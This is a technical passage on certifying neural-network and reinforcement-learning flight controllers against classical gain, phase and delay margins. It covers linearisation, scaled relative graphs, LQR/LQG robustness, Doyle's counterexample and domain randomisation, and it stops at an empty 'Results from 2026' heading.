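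**Simulation.** A simulation can include the full nonlinear equations, so the controller need not be linear. MIL-F-9490D already required any analysis of the margins to include major nonlinearities. Townsend and Raymond were thinking of nonlinearities in the hardware, such as actuators with limited speed and linkages with play. They advise engineers to measure the frequency response in simulation at several amplitudes of control-surface movement. They also suggest combining simulation with linear analysis, because simulation usually handles nonlinearity better and linear analysis usually represents structural vibration better. Measuring the frequency response at several amplitudes would also work for a nonlinear controller, although it tests only the amplitudes and conditions that the engineers choose.

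Evidence from simulation depends on the accuracy of the model. The FDA expects that the patient model used to evaluate a device will generally differ from the simpler one used to design its controller, and asks for the evaluation model to be compared with experimental or clinical data not used to build it. This is especially important for a controller trained in simulation, because testing it in the same simulator can't show whether it has learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

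**Ground test.** Engineers then run the real computers, sensors and actuators, often connected to a simulated plant. This can expose delays and hardware limits that the model left out, provided the test equipment does not add significant delays. Aircraft manufacturers also shake the complete airframe and measure its vibration, mainly to correct the structural model used in the earlier analysis. Under MIL-F-9490D, every loop must have a gain margin of at least 6 dB at zero airspeed, and still have 4.5 dB after wear tests. These hardware tests do not inherently require a linear controller, but the calculations that use the corrected structural model may.

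Townsend and Raymond describe a fault that appeared only at this stage. When engineers first installed a new stick-steering autopilot in a B-52 bomber, the control column began to oscillate at 4.2 Hz on the ground, and the oscillation grew until the system disconnected itself. The loop that caused it ran through the column and the force sensor and did not involve the airflow. The engineers fixed it by changing a filter and moving the sensor.

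Flight tests check the real aircraft, including its controller, and do not assume that the controller is linear. The FAA treats full-scale flight flutter tests as the final verification of aeroelastic stability. But a test programme covers a limited number of speeds, altitudes and loadings, and it cannot measure every margin. If engineers raise the loop gain in flight, they have to stop when the mode with the smallest margin becomes unstable. According to Townsend and Raymond, that is normally a low-frequency mode, so the gain margins at higher frequencies cannot be observed. They expected most manufacturers to show compliance with the margin table by analysis for this reason. The largest margins in the table are therefore the hardest to confirm in flight, and the evidence for them depends most on linear analysis, which does not directly apply to a neural network.

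## Applying the margins to a learned controller by linearising it

Engineers can apply linear analysis to a neural network by replacing it with a linear approximation. Near a steady condition, small changes in the network's inputs produce nearly proportional changes in its output. The constants of proportionality define a linear controller, which has ordinary gain and phase margins. The calculation is quick, but its results hold only for small motions around the conditions the engineer chose.

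### Why a network has no transfer function

Gain and phase margins are defined for linear, time-invariant loops, because these are the only loops in which the gain and phase shift of a sine wave depend on its frequency alone. Linearity makes the gain and phase shift independent of the wave's amplitude, and time invariance makes them independent of when it arrives.

A network is not linear. Suppose a network computes u = tanh(e), a smooth curve that levels off at ±1. An error of 0.1 gives an output of 0.0997, a gain of almost one, but an error of 3 gives 0.995, a gain of a third. A large sine wave comes out flattened, so the output contains frequencies that were not in the input. The gain for small changes also depends on the operating point, and is 1 around an error of zero and 0.42 around a constant error of 1.

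*An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026) describes a network that controls the power converters of an electric train. The network's transfer function is hard to find, so the paper uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input, in a stability test for nonlinear systems. The test can show that the loop settles, but it does not give a margin in decibels or degrees. To get one, the engineer has to form a linear loop.

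### From a network to its margins

The engineer first finds the equilibrium, the state in which nothing changes, by numerically solving f(x, N(x)) = 0, where the plant obeys ẋ = f(x, u) and the network computes u = N(x). *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) points out that the solution is generally not the target state, because a trained network only approximates the output that would hold the plant there. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this mismatch by leaving out the network's constant terms, so that zero input gives zero output.

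Next the engineer differentiates the network at the equilibrium. Machine-learning software does this exactly, with the same routine that it uses in training. The result is the Jacobian K, and for small deviations the network behaves like the linear controller δu = K δx. Linearising the plant at the same point gives δẋ = A δx + B δu. The closed loop is then δẋ = (A + BK) δx, which is stable if every eigenvalue of A + BK has a negative real part. Cutting the loop at the control signal gives the loop transfer function

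L(s) = −K (sI − A)⁻¹ B,

and the engineer reads off the margins as for any other linear loop, then repeats the calculation at every operating point.

Some networks have no derivative at certain points. The popular ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. If the equilibrium falls on such a kink, the network has no single Jacobian there. Smooth units avoid this problem. Alternatively, *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) suggests computing upper and lower linear bounds on the network's output over a region and taking a gain from those bounds.

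Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, applied the procedure to 27 networks of different sizes, all with smooth units. The networks had learned to imitate energy-saving manoeuvres of a simulated quadcopter from 11.8 million examples. All 27 gave a stable hover. Izzo and colleagues then added a delay to each network's input. The shortest delay that brought an eigenvalue to the edge of instability ranged from 0.022 to 0.140 s.

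How well a network had learned did not determine its delay margin. The three networks with a single hidden layer imitated the manoeuvres worst, with three to five times the average error of most others, yet they tolerated the most delay, at least 0.134 s. Two networks with nine hidden layers had the same average error, but one tolerated 0.047 s of delay and the other 0.024 s. An engineer therefore has to compute the margins of each trained network and recompute them after retraining.

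A designer can also fix the linear behaviour in advance. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) subtracts the network's slope at the target state and adds that of a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear design. The margins at that state are then exactly the regulator's, however the network was trained, though the controller can behave differently elsewhere.

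### Memory, past inputs and sampling

Many networks receive several past measurements as well as the latest one. The Jacobian then contains one slope for each measurement, and the linearised controller is a digital filter. Suppose a network samples the error every 0.05 s and has a slope of 3 for the latest error and −2 for the one before. Its response at frequency ω is 3 − 2e^(−0.05iω). For slow signals, the gain is close to 1, the sum of the slopes. At 1.56 rad/s, the gain crossover of the antenna motor with actuator lag, the filter adds 9° of phase lead, which improves the phase margin. At the highest frequency the sampling can represent, the gain is 5. Using only the slope for the latest error, or only the sum of the slopes, would therefore give the wrong margins.

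Recurrent networks keep an internal memory m, which they update at each step. To linearise the network, the engineer finds the equilibrium of the memory along with that of the plant, then differentiates the update rule and the output rule. This gives the four matrices of an ordinary linear controller with internal state. Memory can matter a great deal, because a network needs it to act as an integrator. Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, trained a missile autopilot with and without memory. Under ideal simulated conditions, the version with memory came within 25 cm of the target every time, and the version without memory did so 6% of the time.

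Digital controllers also add delay. Holding the output constant between samples acts roughly like a delay of half a sampling period, and evaluating the network can take up to another full period. A continuous-time analysis has to include this total delay of up to one and a half periods. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a typical delay margin of at least one sampling period for a robust design, with a minimum of three quarters of a period.

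### A network whose slope depends on airspeed

Suppose the antenna motor with actuator lag is on an aircraft, and a network replaces its proportional controller. The network receives the pointing error and the airspeed, and its output is zero whenever the error is zero. The motor itself does not depend on airspeed. At any fixed airspeed, the linearised controller is then a single number k, the slope of the output with respect to the error, and the loop transfer function is

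L(s) = 4k / (s(s+2)(0.1s+1)).

Changing k changes the gain of the loop but not its phase, so the phase crossover stays at 4.47 rad/s. The gain there is k/6, so the gain margin is 6/k.

| | Slope 1 | Slope 3 | Slope 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain margin (upper limit) | 6 (15.6 dB) | 2 (6.0 dB) | unstable |
| Phase margin | 43° | 16° | unstable |
| Delay margin | 0.48 s | 0.09 s | unstable |
| Disk margin α | 0.70 | 0.25 | unstable |
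| Overshoot | 25% | 64% | unstable |
| Settling time (2%) | 4.4 s | 9.0 s | unstable |

At slope 3, the gain crossover satisfies ω√(ω²+4)·√(1+0.01ω²) = 12, so ω = 3.10 rad/s. The phase there is −90° − 57.2° − 17.2° = −164.4°, so the phase margin is just under 16°. The loop would meet a 6 dB gain requirement exactly but fall well short of a 45° phase requirement. At slope 7, the gain at the phase crossover is 7/6, so the loop is unstable and an oscillation doubles in size about every 6 s.

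Sampling makes the slope-3 case worse. With 20 samples per second, the delay can reach 0.075 s, which leaves about 0.012 s of the delay margin, or a quarter of a sampling period. This is well below the textbook minimum.

### What the linear margins leave out

Checking a grid of operating points doesn't directly test the conditions between them. If the network's slope is 1 at 100 m/s and 3 at 140 m/s, a classical gain schedule that interpolates between those values has a slope of 2 at 120 m/s, but the network's slope there could be 7, which would make the loop unstable. A finer grid helps, and each point takes only one differentiation, but a proved limit on how fast the slope can change is better. If the slope changes by at most 0.1 for each metre per second, it can't exceed 4 anywhere between the two points, and the gain margin there is at least 1.5.

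The margins also describe only small signals. A network with a few ReLU units can compute

u = e + 6·max(0, e−1) − 6·max(0, −e−1),

which has a slope of 1 for errors between −1° and 1° and a slope of 7 outside that range. Linearised at zero error, it has the same 15.6 dB and 43° as before. For an error of 20°, however, the ratio of output to error is 6.7, which is more than the loop can tolerate.

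Saturation instead lowers the effective gain, because an actuator at its limit gives less output than the controller commands. The antenna motor tolerates any reduction in gain, but an aircraft that is unstable without its controller has a lower gain limit, and saturation can take the effective gain below it.

Linearisation also assumes that the operating point stays fixed. If the airspeed changes about as fast as the loop responds, a loop that is stable at every fixed airspeed can still become unstable. Many manoeuvres also have no equilibrium. Izzo and colleagues handle one such case, a sideways move of 4 m, by expressing the quadcopter's whole trajectory as a seventh-order polynomial in its starting state. They estimate that the network still brings the quadcopter to its target if the starting state is off by about 0.1 in the model's units, such as metres. This estimate is useful for that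 one manoeuvre, but it is not a margin against errors in the plant.

Classical gain-scheduled controllers share most of these limits. Engineers also linearise them at a grid of points and assume slow changes between those points, and their actuators also saturate. Gaudet notes that such a controller can pass every linear check at a flight condition where the real, nonlinear system is unstable, particularly at hypersonic speeds, where the aerodynamics are strongly nonlinear. These controllers therefore already need extensive random simulation before a flight test. It would be unfair to reject a network for gaps in the evidence that authorities accept in conventional controllers.

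A classical controller, though, is usually linear in the error at a fixed point in its schedule, so only the plant and the actuators make the response depend on signal size. Its gains also follow a simple interpolation rule in two or three variables. A network may have a dozen inputs that affect its slope, and a grid with ten values for each would have a trillion points. Gaudet proposes a compromise in which the network only adjusts the gains of a conventional autopilot, within limits that keep the linear margins adequate. In his simulations, this version beat the conventional autopilot but did worse than a network with full control.

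### Describing functions

The oldest substitute for a transfer function is the describing function N(A), which depends on the amplitude A of the input sine wave. To find it, the engineer feeds the sine wave into the nonlinear block and divides the part of the output at the same frequency by the input. The loop then has a separate Nyquist curve for each amplitude, and the engineer can read a gain margin from each.

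For the ReLU network above and A of at least 1°,

N(A) = 7 − (12/π)·(arcsin(1/A) + √(1 − 1/A²)/A).

At an amplitude of 2° this gives a gain of 3.3, so the gain margin falls from 6 to 1.8. The gain reaches 6 at 7.6°, where no margin remains. By this method, oscillations smaller than 7.6° should die away and larger ones should grow, which could not have been predicted from the linear margins at zero error.

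This prediction is not guaranteed to hold, because it ignores the other frequencies in the network's output. Ignoring them is reasonable in the motor loop, because the motor and actuator pass the next frequency in the series about 13 times more weakly than the main one. The prediction could be badly wrong in a loop with a lightly damped structural vibration at that next frequency. The method is also harder to apply when a network has many inputs, because the inputs can have different amplitudes and phases.

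### Scaled relative graphs

Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre (2021), in *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis*, replace the Nyquist curve with an object that exists for nonlinear systems too. They take two input signals, u₁ and u₂, and the corresponding outputs, y₁ and y₂. The size of a signal, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the integral of its square. Each pair of inputs gives a complex number whose magnitude is

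‖y₁ − y₂‖ / ‖u₁ − u₂‖

and whose angle, taken with both signs, is the angle between the two differences. The magnitude acts as a gain and the angle as a phase. The set of these numbers for all pairs of inputs is the scaled relative graph. For a stable linear system, the Nyquist curve determines it completely.

Chaffey and colleagues prove a counterpart of Nyquist's criterion. It applies when the open loop is stable in the sense that a limited difference between two inputs causes a limited difference in outputs. If the graph of the loop does not touch −1, even when shrunk by any factor down to zero, the closed loop is stable in the same sense. The shortest distance from the graph to −1 is then a stability margin. If the distance is 0.5, a change in the command can change the error signal by at most twice the size of that change. *Loop Shaping with Scaled Relative Graphs* (2022) describes the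 distance between the graphs of two systems in feedback as an incremental disk margin.

Unlike a describing function, this gives a guarantee for signals of every size and shape, but the guarantee is conservative. For a network with one input and one output, the engineer usually knows only the range of its slopes. Chaffey and colleagues show that if the slope always lies between μ and λ, the graph lies inside a disk that crosses the real axis at μ and λ.

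If the network's slope with respect to error always lies between 1 and k in the antenna motor example, a slope of 1 can be treated as part of the motor loop, which is then stable. The remaining slope lies between 0 and k − 1. The two graphs stay apart as long as the real part of the motor loop's closed-loop response stays above −1/(k − 1). Its lowest value is −0.58, so the guarantee holds for slopes between 1 and 2.7. This is conservative, since a constant slope of 5 is also stable, but the guarantee covers large errors and, because the slope limits apply at every instant, airspeed changes of any speed.

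Replacing a system with its graph loses some information. Chaffey and colleagues show that a ReLU unit and a saturating actuator have the same graph, although only the actuator's gain falls for large signals. Their theorem excludes an open loop that contains an integrator, so the example first moved part of the network into the motor loop. *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends the graphs to such systems, which can turn a finite input into an output of unlimited size. According to the paper, it is often difficult to work out which inputs such a system can accept.

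Other recent work brings back frequency and amplitude. *Nonlinear Bandwidth and Bode Diagrams based on Scaled Relative Graphs* (2025) uses the graphs to define a bandwidth for nonlinear systems without restricting the inputs to sine waves. In *Amplitude-Dependent Bode Diagrams via Scaled Relative Graphs*, Krebbekx, Tóth and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed upper limit on gain for each input frequency and amplitude. For very small signals, the result matches the linear frequency response. The method applies to a linear system in feedback with one memoryless nonlinear function. A small network that receives only the error could be that function, but a recurrent network could not. Krebbekx and colleagues demonstrate the method on a model of a phase-locked loop, not on a network.

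For large networks, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a simpler description. One of its tests needs only a limit on how much the network can amplify the difference between two inputs, and separate algorithms estimate this limit. A solver then checks a matrix condition whose size depends on the plant model and the width of the network's last layer, but not on the number of layers, so the test can handle deep networks. But this limit contains no phase information, so the test can reject a loop that is stable only because the network's output acts in the right direction.

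### The delay margin, and controllers that keep learning

Engineers working on adaptive flight control met the same difficulty before neural networks became popular. Cao and Hovakimyan, in *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller*, observe that the gain margin carries over to nonlinear systems, because any signal can be multiplied by a constant. The phase margin does not carry over as simply, because a nonlinear system has no single phase to shift. They use the delay margin instead, since a delay means the same thing in any loop.

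The most direct way to find it is to lengthen a delay inserted in a simulation until the loop becomes unstable. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) did this for a learned missile autopilot at three altitudes, after finding the gain margin by raising a gain in the same place. It converted the delay to a phase margin by multiplying the delay by the frequency of the resulting oscillation and by 360°. For the slope-3 motor loop, this conversion gives the 16° in the table. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, recommends gain and delay tests for any controller, including learned ones, because they treat it as a black box. He reports that experienced engineers already use tests of 6 dB or more on nonlinear systems, both at chosen operating points and with hardware in the loop.

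A simulated delay margin is only an upper limit on the true one. If a simulation diverges with a delay of 0.1 s, the margin in that model is below 0.1 s. If it doesn't diverge, another starting state or a larger command might still make it do so. The ReLU network tolerates 0.48 s of delay when the error is small, but with a large enough error it is unstable even without delay. In *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis* (NASA, 2009), Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues did not expect simulated delay margins to be sufficient for adaptive control without analytical tools.

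Analytical methods give lower limits on the delay margin, which can be far below the true value. Nguyen and colleagues compare several methods on a simple linear loop whose exact delay margin is 0.604 s. One proof method guarantees only 0.167 s, and another gives no result. A common approximation of the delay gives 0.667 s, which is too high and therefore unsafe.

Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas, in *Time Delay Margin Analysis for an Adaptive Controller*, computed both limits for an adaptive controller on a model of the X-15 rocket aircraft. They required a delay margin of 140 ms, equivalent to a phase margin of 45° at the aircraft's bandwidth. With adaptation switched off, the loop is linear and has a delay margin of 151 ms. At adaptation rates above 0.01, simulations diverged at delays below 140 ms, so the controller failed the requirement. Adaptation helped the aircraft only above about the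 same rate. At lower rates, their best proof guaranteed a margin of 110 ms, which left open whether the controller met the requirement. The proof was near the limit of the available computing power, even though the model had only four state variables.

Linearising this controller at its equilibrium would not have revealed the problem. The adaptive part of its output is the product of the aircraft's state and the adapted parameters, and both are zero at equilibrium. The product of small changes in both is negligible, so the adaptive part drops out of the linearised loop, which has a delay margin of 151 ms at every adaptation rate.

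The margins of a controller that keeps learning in service change with its parameters. If learning raised the slope in the antenna example from 1 to 3, the phase margin would fall from 43° to 16° even though the plant stayed the same. The parameter updates also create a feedback path that can reduce the margins further. In *Adaptive and Efficient Model Predictive Control for Booster Reentry* (2021), adding an adaptive element to a rocket booster's controller severely reduced the delay margin found in simulation.

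Nguyen and colleagues point out that ordinary margins can be used again once adaptation stops or the parameters settle. Another approach makes the margin part of the learning rule. *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis* estimates the phase margin while the controller adapts, and adjusts the adaptation rate to keep the margin above a required value.

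## Margins of controllers trained to maximise a reward

Linearisation gives a trained network's margins, but it does not explain why some training runs end with good margins and others with poor ones. The usual reward is based on tracking error and control effort, so any robustness can only be a by-product of good performance. In the 1960s and 1970s, control theorists studied whether controllers that minimise a quadratic cost are robust as a by-product, and found that this depends on what the controller can measure.

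### When the controller measures every state

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the cost

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

for a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu, and it measures the whole state x without error. Agyei and colleagues used the negative of such a cost as their reward. The optimal controller is a fixed set of gains, u = −Kx, which engineers compute from A, B, Q and R by solving the Riccati equation.

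Cutting the loop at the control signal gives L(s) = K(sI − A)⁻¹B. For a plant with one input, the Riccati equation implies that

|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + (1/R)·‖Q^½(iωI − A)⁻¹B‖².

The last term cannot be negative, so the Nyquist curve never comes closer than 1 to the critical point −1. Kalman derived this inequality, and the margins follow from it by geometry. Multiplying the loop gain by g has the same effect as moving the critical point to −1/g. The circle of radius 1 around −1, which the curve cannot enter, covers the real axis from −2 to 0, so it contains the moved point for every g above 1/2. For phase, the curve can meet the unit circle only at points at least 1 away from −1, which are at least 60° around the circle from it.

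The gain can therefore halve or grow without limit, and the phase margin is at least 60°. Safonov and Athans extended the result to plants with several inputs, where either the gains or the phases of all the inputs may change at once. For a single input, the inequality also guarantees a symmetric disk margin of 2/3, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

The antenna motor from the first section shows the benefit. Suppose the controller also measures the motor's speed, and the cost is 16 times the squared position error plus the squared control signal. The optimal gains are 4 on position and 1.46 on speed. The position gain is the same as before, but the speed feedback raises the phase margin from 52° to 81° and the delay margin from 0.58 to 0.80 s.

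These margins apply to the modelled plant, which leaves out the actuator lag of 0.1 s. If the designer raises the weight on position from 16 to a million, the calculated phase margin is still 66°, but the crossover frequency rises to 48 rad/s and the delay margin falls to 24 ms. The actuator lag then makes the loop unstable.

The guarantee also applies only at the plant's input, not at its sensors. If there are several inputs, R must be diagonal, because otherwise the gain margins can be arbitrarily small. Sampling weakens the guarantee too. Postlethwaite (2000) notes in an email that the margins of a sampled LQR approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate rises. At a low rate they can be much smaller. Suppose an unstable plant's state triples between samples, so that x(t+1) = 3x(t) + u(t), and the penalty on control effort is almost zero. The optimal controller is then u = −3x,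 and a gain change of more than a third in either direction makes the loop unstable.

*Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) proves the same gain and phase margins for nonlinear plants whose controllers are optimal and measure every state, under conditions that include the plant being linear in the control signal. This is encouraging for neural networks, because the optimal controller of a nonlinear plant is usually nonlinear. But the theorem applies to the exactly optimal controller, which a trained network only approximates.

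Policy iteration trains a controller by alternately evaluating and improving it. For linear plants, Pang and Jiang (2021) prove in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that it ends near the optimal (LQR) gain if the error in each round is small enough. The margins then end near the LQR margins, because they vary continuously with the gain. *On the Robustness of Derivative-free Methods for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) studies the related problem of training with gradients estimated from perturbed samples of the cost. "Robust" and "robustness" in these titles describe the training process, not the finished loop.

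Bowerfind, Kirchner and Hewer (2026), in *A Data-Driven Algorithm for Model-Free Control Synthesis*, estimate the LQR gain from recorded data, without a model of the plant. They flew a small uncrewed aircraft in windy conditions using the resulting roll controller. A gain estimated from noisy data is not exactly optimal, so an engineer would still have to check its margins.

### Doyle's counterexample

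Few controllers can measure the whole state. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, random noise disturbs the plant and the controller receives only some noisy measurements. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies the LQR gain to the estimate. The filter combines each new measurement with a prediction from the plant model.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins this combination always has. His abstract consists of three words: "There are none."

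His example is a plant with the transfer function 1/(s − 1)², which has two states and a measurement of only the first. Process noise of intensity σ pushes both states equally, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller gain on each estimated state is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the plant's true gain is m times the value in the model, the loop can be stable only if

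1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

As q and σ grow, both limits approach 1, so an arbitrarily small gain error can make the loop unstable. At q = σ = 1000, the upper limit is 1.0009. Small values of q and σ do not help much, because d and f always exceed 4. No choice of weights lets the gain rise by more than 6.25% without making the loop unstable.

The filter causes the problem because it uses the model's gain to predict how the plant will respond to the control signal. If the true gain is different, the prediction has an error proportional to the control signal. The control signal depends on the estimate, so the error feeds back into itself. An LQR uses direct measurements of the state, so it doesn't need a prediction.

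Doyle adds that stable plants can have equally small margins. He also notes that engineers often lowered the weight on control effort or assumed more process noise, hoping to make a design less sensitive, but that both changes reduce the margins in his example. He advised testing the margins of each LQG design.

### Reinforcement learning on the same problem

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) point out that LQG control is a special case of RL with partial observation, in which the policy receives incomplete or noisy information about the state. The reward is the negative of the LQG cost. An RL algorithm that solved such a problem perfectly would find the LQG controller, including its poor margins. Better training cannot fix this, because the fragile controller maximises the reward.

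The experiment used Doyle's plant, sampled every 0.1 s, with the noise and cost weights set to 1000. The policy was a linear controller with two internal states and four adjustable parameters, not a neural network. Training started from 30,000 random parameter settings and took 100 gradient steps from each. The table compares the best result with the optimal controller.

| | Optimal LQG controller | Trained policy |
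|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Gain range with a stable loop | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | ±0.07° | ±0.33° |
| Disk margin α | 0.0007 | 0.009 |

The trained policy scores about 8% worse on the control objective and has slightly better margins, but a gain increase of 1.1%, or less than 0.1 dB, still makes it unstable. The military table for aircraft requires at least 4.5 dB at normal operating speeds. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that such a policy could fail when engineers move it from the simulator to the real plant, or from one robot to another of the same type, because manufacturing tolerances alone could exceed its margins.

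The training run calculated the reward and its gradient exactly from the plant model, whereas an RL algorithm normally estimates both from many noisy simulations. The experiment therefore shows what training on this reward produces when data are unlimited. With limited data, training could end at a different controller, with better or worse margins. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (Song, Gros and Iannelli, 2025) shows that, even in the simpler LQR problem, noise biases the gradient estimate when an algorithm uses ordinary least squares, and proposes a correction.

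In their other example, Venkataraman and Seiler trained a policy to control a simplified flexible aircraft, which has a slow rigid motion at 1 rad/s and a lightly damped vibration at 10 rad/s. The optimal LQG controller has four internal states, but they allowed the policy only three, so training could not reach the optimum. Over 25 training runs, the cost ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. The gain change that the disk margin guarantees the loop can tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%. The final reward is therefore a poor predictor of the margin, and restricting the policy to a simpler form does not reliably prevent fragility.

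### Random gain changes during training

As a remedy, Venkataraman and Seiler propose varying the plant's gain randomly during training. In each simulation or experiment, they multiply the control signal by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. A policy that is unstable at a gain of 1.05 then scores very badly in some runs, so training moves away from it. The method needs no plant model, and if the plant has several inputs, each can have its own random factor.

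The experiments used values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 training runs at each value for Doyle's plant and 25 for the flexible aircraft. In both examples, the disk margin rose with b, but so did the cost on the nominal plant. The designer can therefore use b to trade performance for robustness. Changing the reward is a less direct way to do this. On Doyle's plant, a lower weight on the state improves the margins, but the effect of the weights on a more complex plant can be hard to predict.

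Adding more process noise during training does not serve the same purpose, and on Doyle's plant it makes the margins worse. A gain error acts inside the loop, where its effect grows with the control signal, whereas noise enters from outside and does not depend on that signal. Noise makes the output fluctuate more but cannot make a linear loop unstable, so training with it does not penalise a policy for being close to instability.

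More noise also makes the optimal filter react more strongly to each measurement, which raises d and narrows the range of gains over which the loop stays stable. In Doyle's formula, raising σ from 1000 to 100,000 with q at 1000 lowers the upper limit from 1.0009 to 1.0001.

The direction of the noise also matters. Doyle's noise pushes both states, whereas a gain error acts only on the second state, where the control signal enters. If the designer assumes noise that enters only there, increasing its assumed intensity restores the LQR margins. With q = 1 and an assumed intensity of 10¹², the gain limits are 0.47 and 167 and the phase margin is 61°. This method is called loop transfer recovery, and *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) applies it to a motor with an elastic shaft. The method needs a plant model, and its guarantee does not cover plants that first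 respond in the wrong direction.

### Why random samples do not guarantee a margin

Random gain changes are a simple form of domain randomisation, a standard method for training robots in simulation. Each simulated run gets random values for uncertain properties of the plant, and training maximises the average reward.

In theory, this average can guarantee a margin. An unstable loop has infinite cost over infinite time. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that the average cost is therefore infinite if the controller fails to stabilise a group of plants that has nonzero probability. If the average cost is finite for gains drawn uniformly from 0.6 to 1.4, the controller stabilises the plant at almost every gain in that range.

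In practice, training uses a limited number of runs of limited length, and over a short run even an unstable loop has a finite cost. The oscillation of the slope-7 antenna loop in the previous section doubles about every 6 s, so it would grow by only a quarter in a 2 s run. *React to Surprises* (2025) found this problem on Doyle's example. Neural policies without a built-in stability constraint often became unstable during training, and longer tests revealed instability that the short training runs had not shown. Policies that were stable by design came close to the optimal cost and stayed stable in the longer tests. But the optimum on this problem has almost no margin, so a loop that is stable with the nominal plant may still not tolerate a gain error.

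The number of samples also limits what random testing can show. If 1,000 new random plants all give a stable loop, an engineer can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of plants in the distribution would give an unstable one. A margin requirement allows no exceptions within its range, and the real aircraft could fall in that 0.3%. Stable loops on the training plants are even weaker evidence, because training adapted the policy to those plants.

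A loop can be stable at two sampled gains but not at every gain between them. Åström and Murray's loop in the first section is stable at its nominal gain and at a twentieth of it, but not at a tenth. Randomising the gain does not directly test the effect of extra delay, so a designer who wants a delay margin should randomise the delay too.

The theory of domain randomisation is mainly about cost. Fujinami and colleagues study an LQR problem in which the designer first estimates the plant from N experiments. They compare three ways to use the estimate:

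- treat it as exact
- minimise the average cost over a range of plants around it
- minimise the worst case over that range, as in robust control

With enough data, the costs of the averaged design and the design that treats the estimate as exact both approach the optimum at the best possible rate. The worst-case design has a weaker guarantee for large N, but its guarantee can take effect with far fewer experiments. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the number of experiments averaging needs for its guarantee falls between those of the other two designs. Their simulations support this, but their proofs do not establish it.

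Their theorem for averaging applies only to a range of plants at most 1/256 wide in their normalised parameters, far less than a doubling of the gain. The range also shrinks as N grows, because more experiments make the estimate more precise. A narrower range makes sense for reducing cost, but a certified controller also has to tolerate changes after the experiments, such as wear. A designer who needs a 6 dB margin should therefore train on the full range of gains, however precise the estimate is.

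*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) makes the requirement explicit by considering only controllers that stabilise every plant in the distribution. If the distribution contains every gain from half to twice the nominal value, any such controller has a 6 dB gain margin by definition. The paper assumes that such a controller exists, and notes that this holds if the plants are similar enough.

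### Training against the worst case

Robust control replaces the average with a limit on the worst case. The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is its largest gain at any frequency. By the small-gain theorem, the combined loop is stable if the mismatch between plant and model has a gain of at most 1/γ and the rest of the loop, as seen from the mismatch, has a gain less than γ. A signal then shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

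Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, build this limit into the training objective. They minimise

(2γ²/τ)·log E[exp((1/(2γ²))·Σ‖y‖²)]

over a long time τ, where y combines the weighted state and control signal. The exponential gives bad outcomes much more weight than an ordinary average does. The same controller is also optimal in a game against an adversary that chooses the disturbance and pays γ² for each unit of its squared size. The algorithm therefore has two loops, an inner one that finds the worst disturbance for the current controller and an outer one that improves the controller against it.

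Cui and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, and that it still ends up near the optimum if each step has a small error. The optimal controller keeps the gain below γ. If the mismatch is at the plant's single input and R = 1, a γ of 2 guarantees stability for gain changes of up to 50% or phase changes of up to 29°. Guaranteeing 45° would require a γ of about 1.3, which may be too low for any controller to achieve with the given plant and cost.

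*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to neural networks. One network controls the plant while another learns to disturb it. A third learns a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that should shrink over time. If this function satisfies a certain inequality, the total tracking error is at most a fixed multiple of the total disturbance.

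The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that the distribution of states settles over time, which already rules out a loop that diverges. The inequality must also hold for a range of starting conditions and disturbances, but training enforces it only on recorded data, so the networks may not meet the theorem's conditions.

Han and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained with a pole length of 0.5 and a cart mass of 1, then varied the length from 0.2 to 2.0 and the mass from 0.4 to 2.0. Their controller dropped the pole less often than the alternatives, and never dropped it for most combinations of length and mass. An LQR performed well near the nominal values but deteriorated quickly away from them, despite its guaranteed margins. Those margins cover gain and phase changes at the input, but a longer pole also changes the plant's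 dynamics.

Both methods assume that the controller receives the full state, so neither covers Doyle's case. For LQG control with a known model, *Robust ℋ2 Performance* (Paganini, 1995) gives conditions that a computer can check to confirm that a controller meets its performance requirement for every plant in a set.

### Results from 2026

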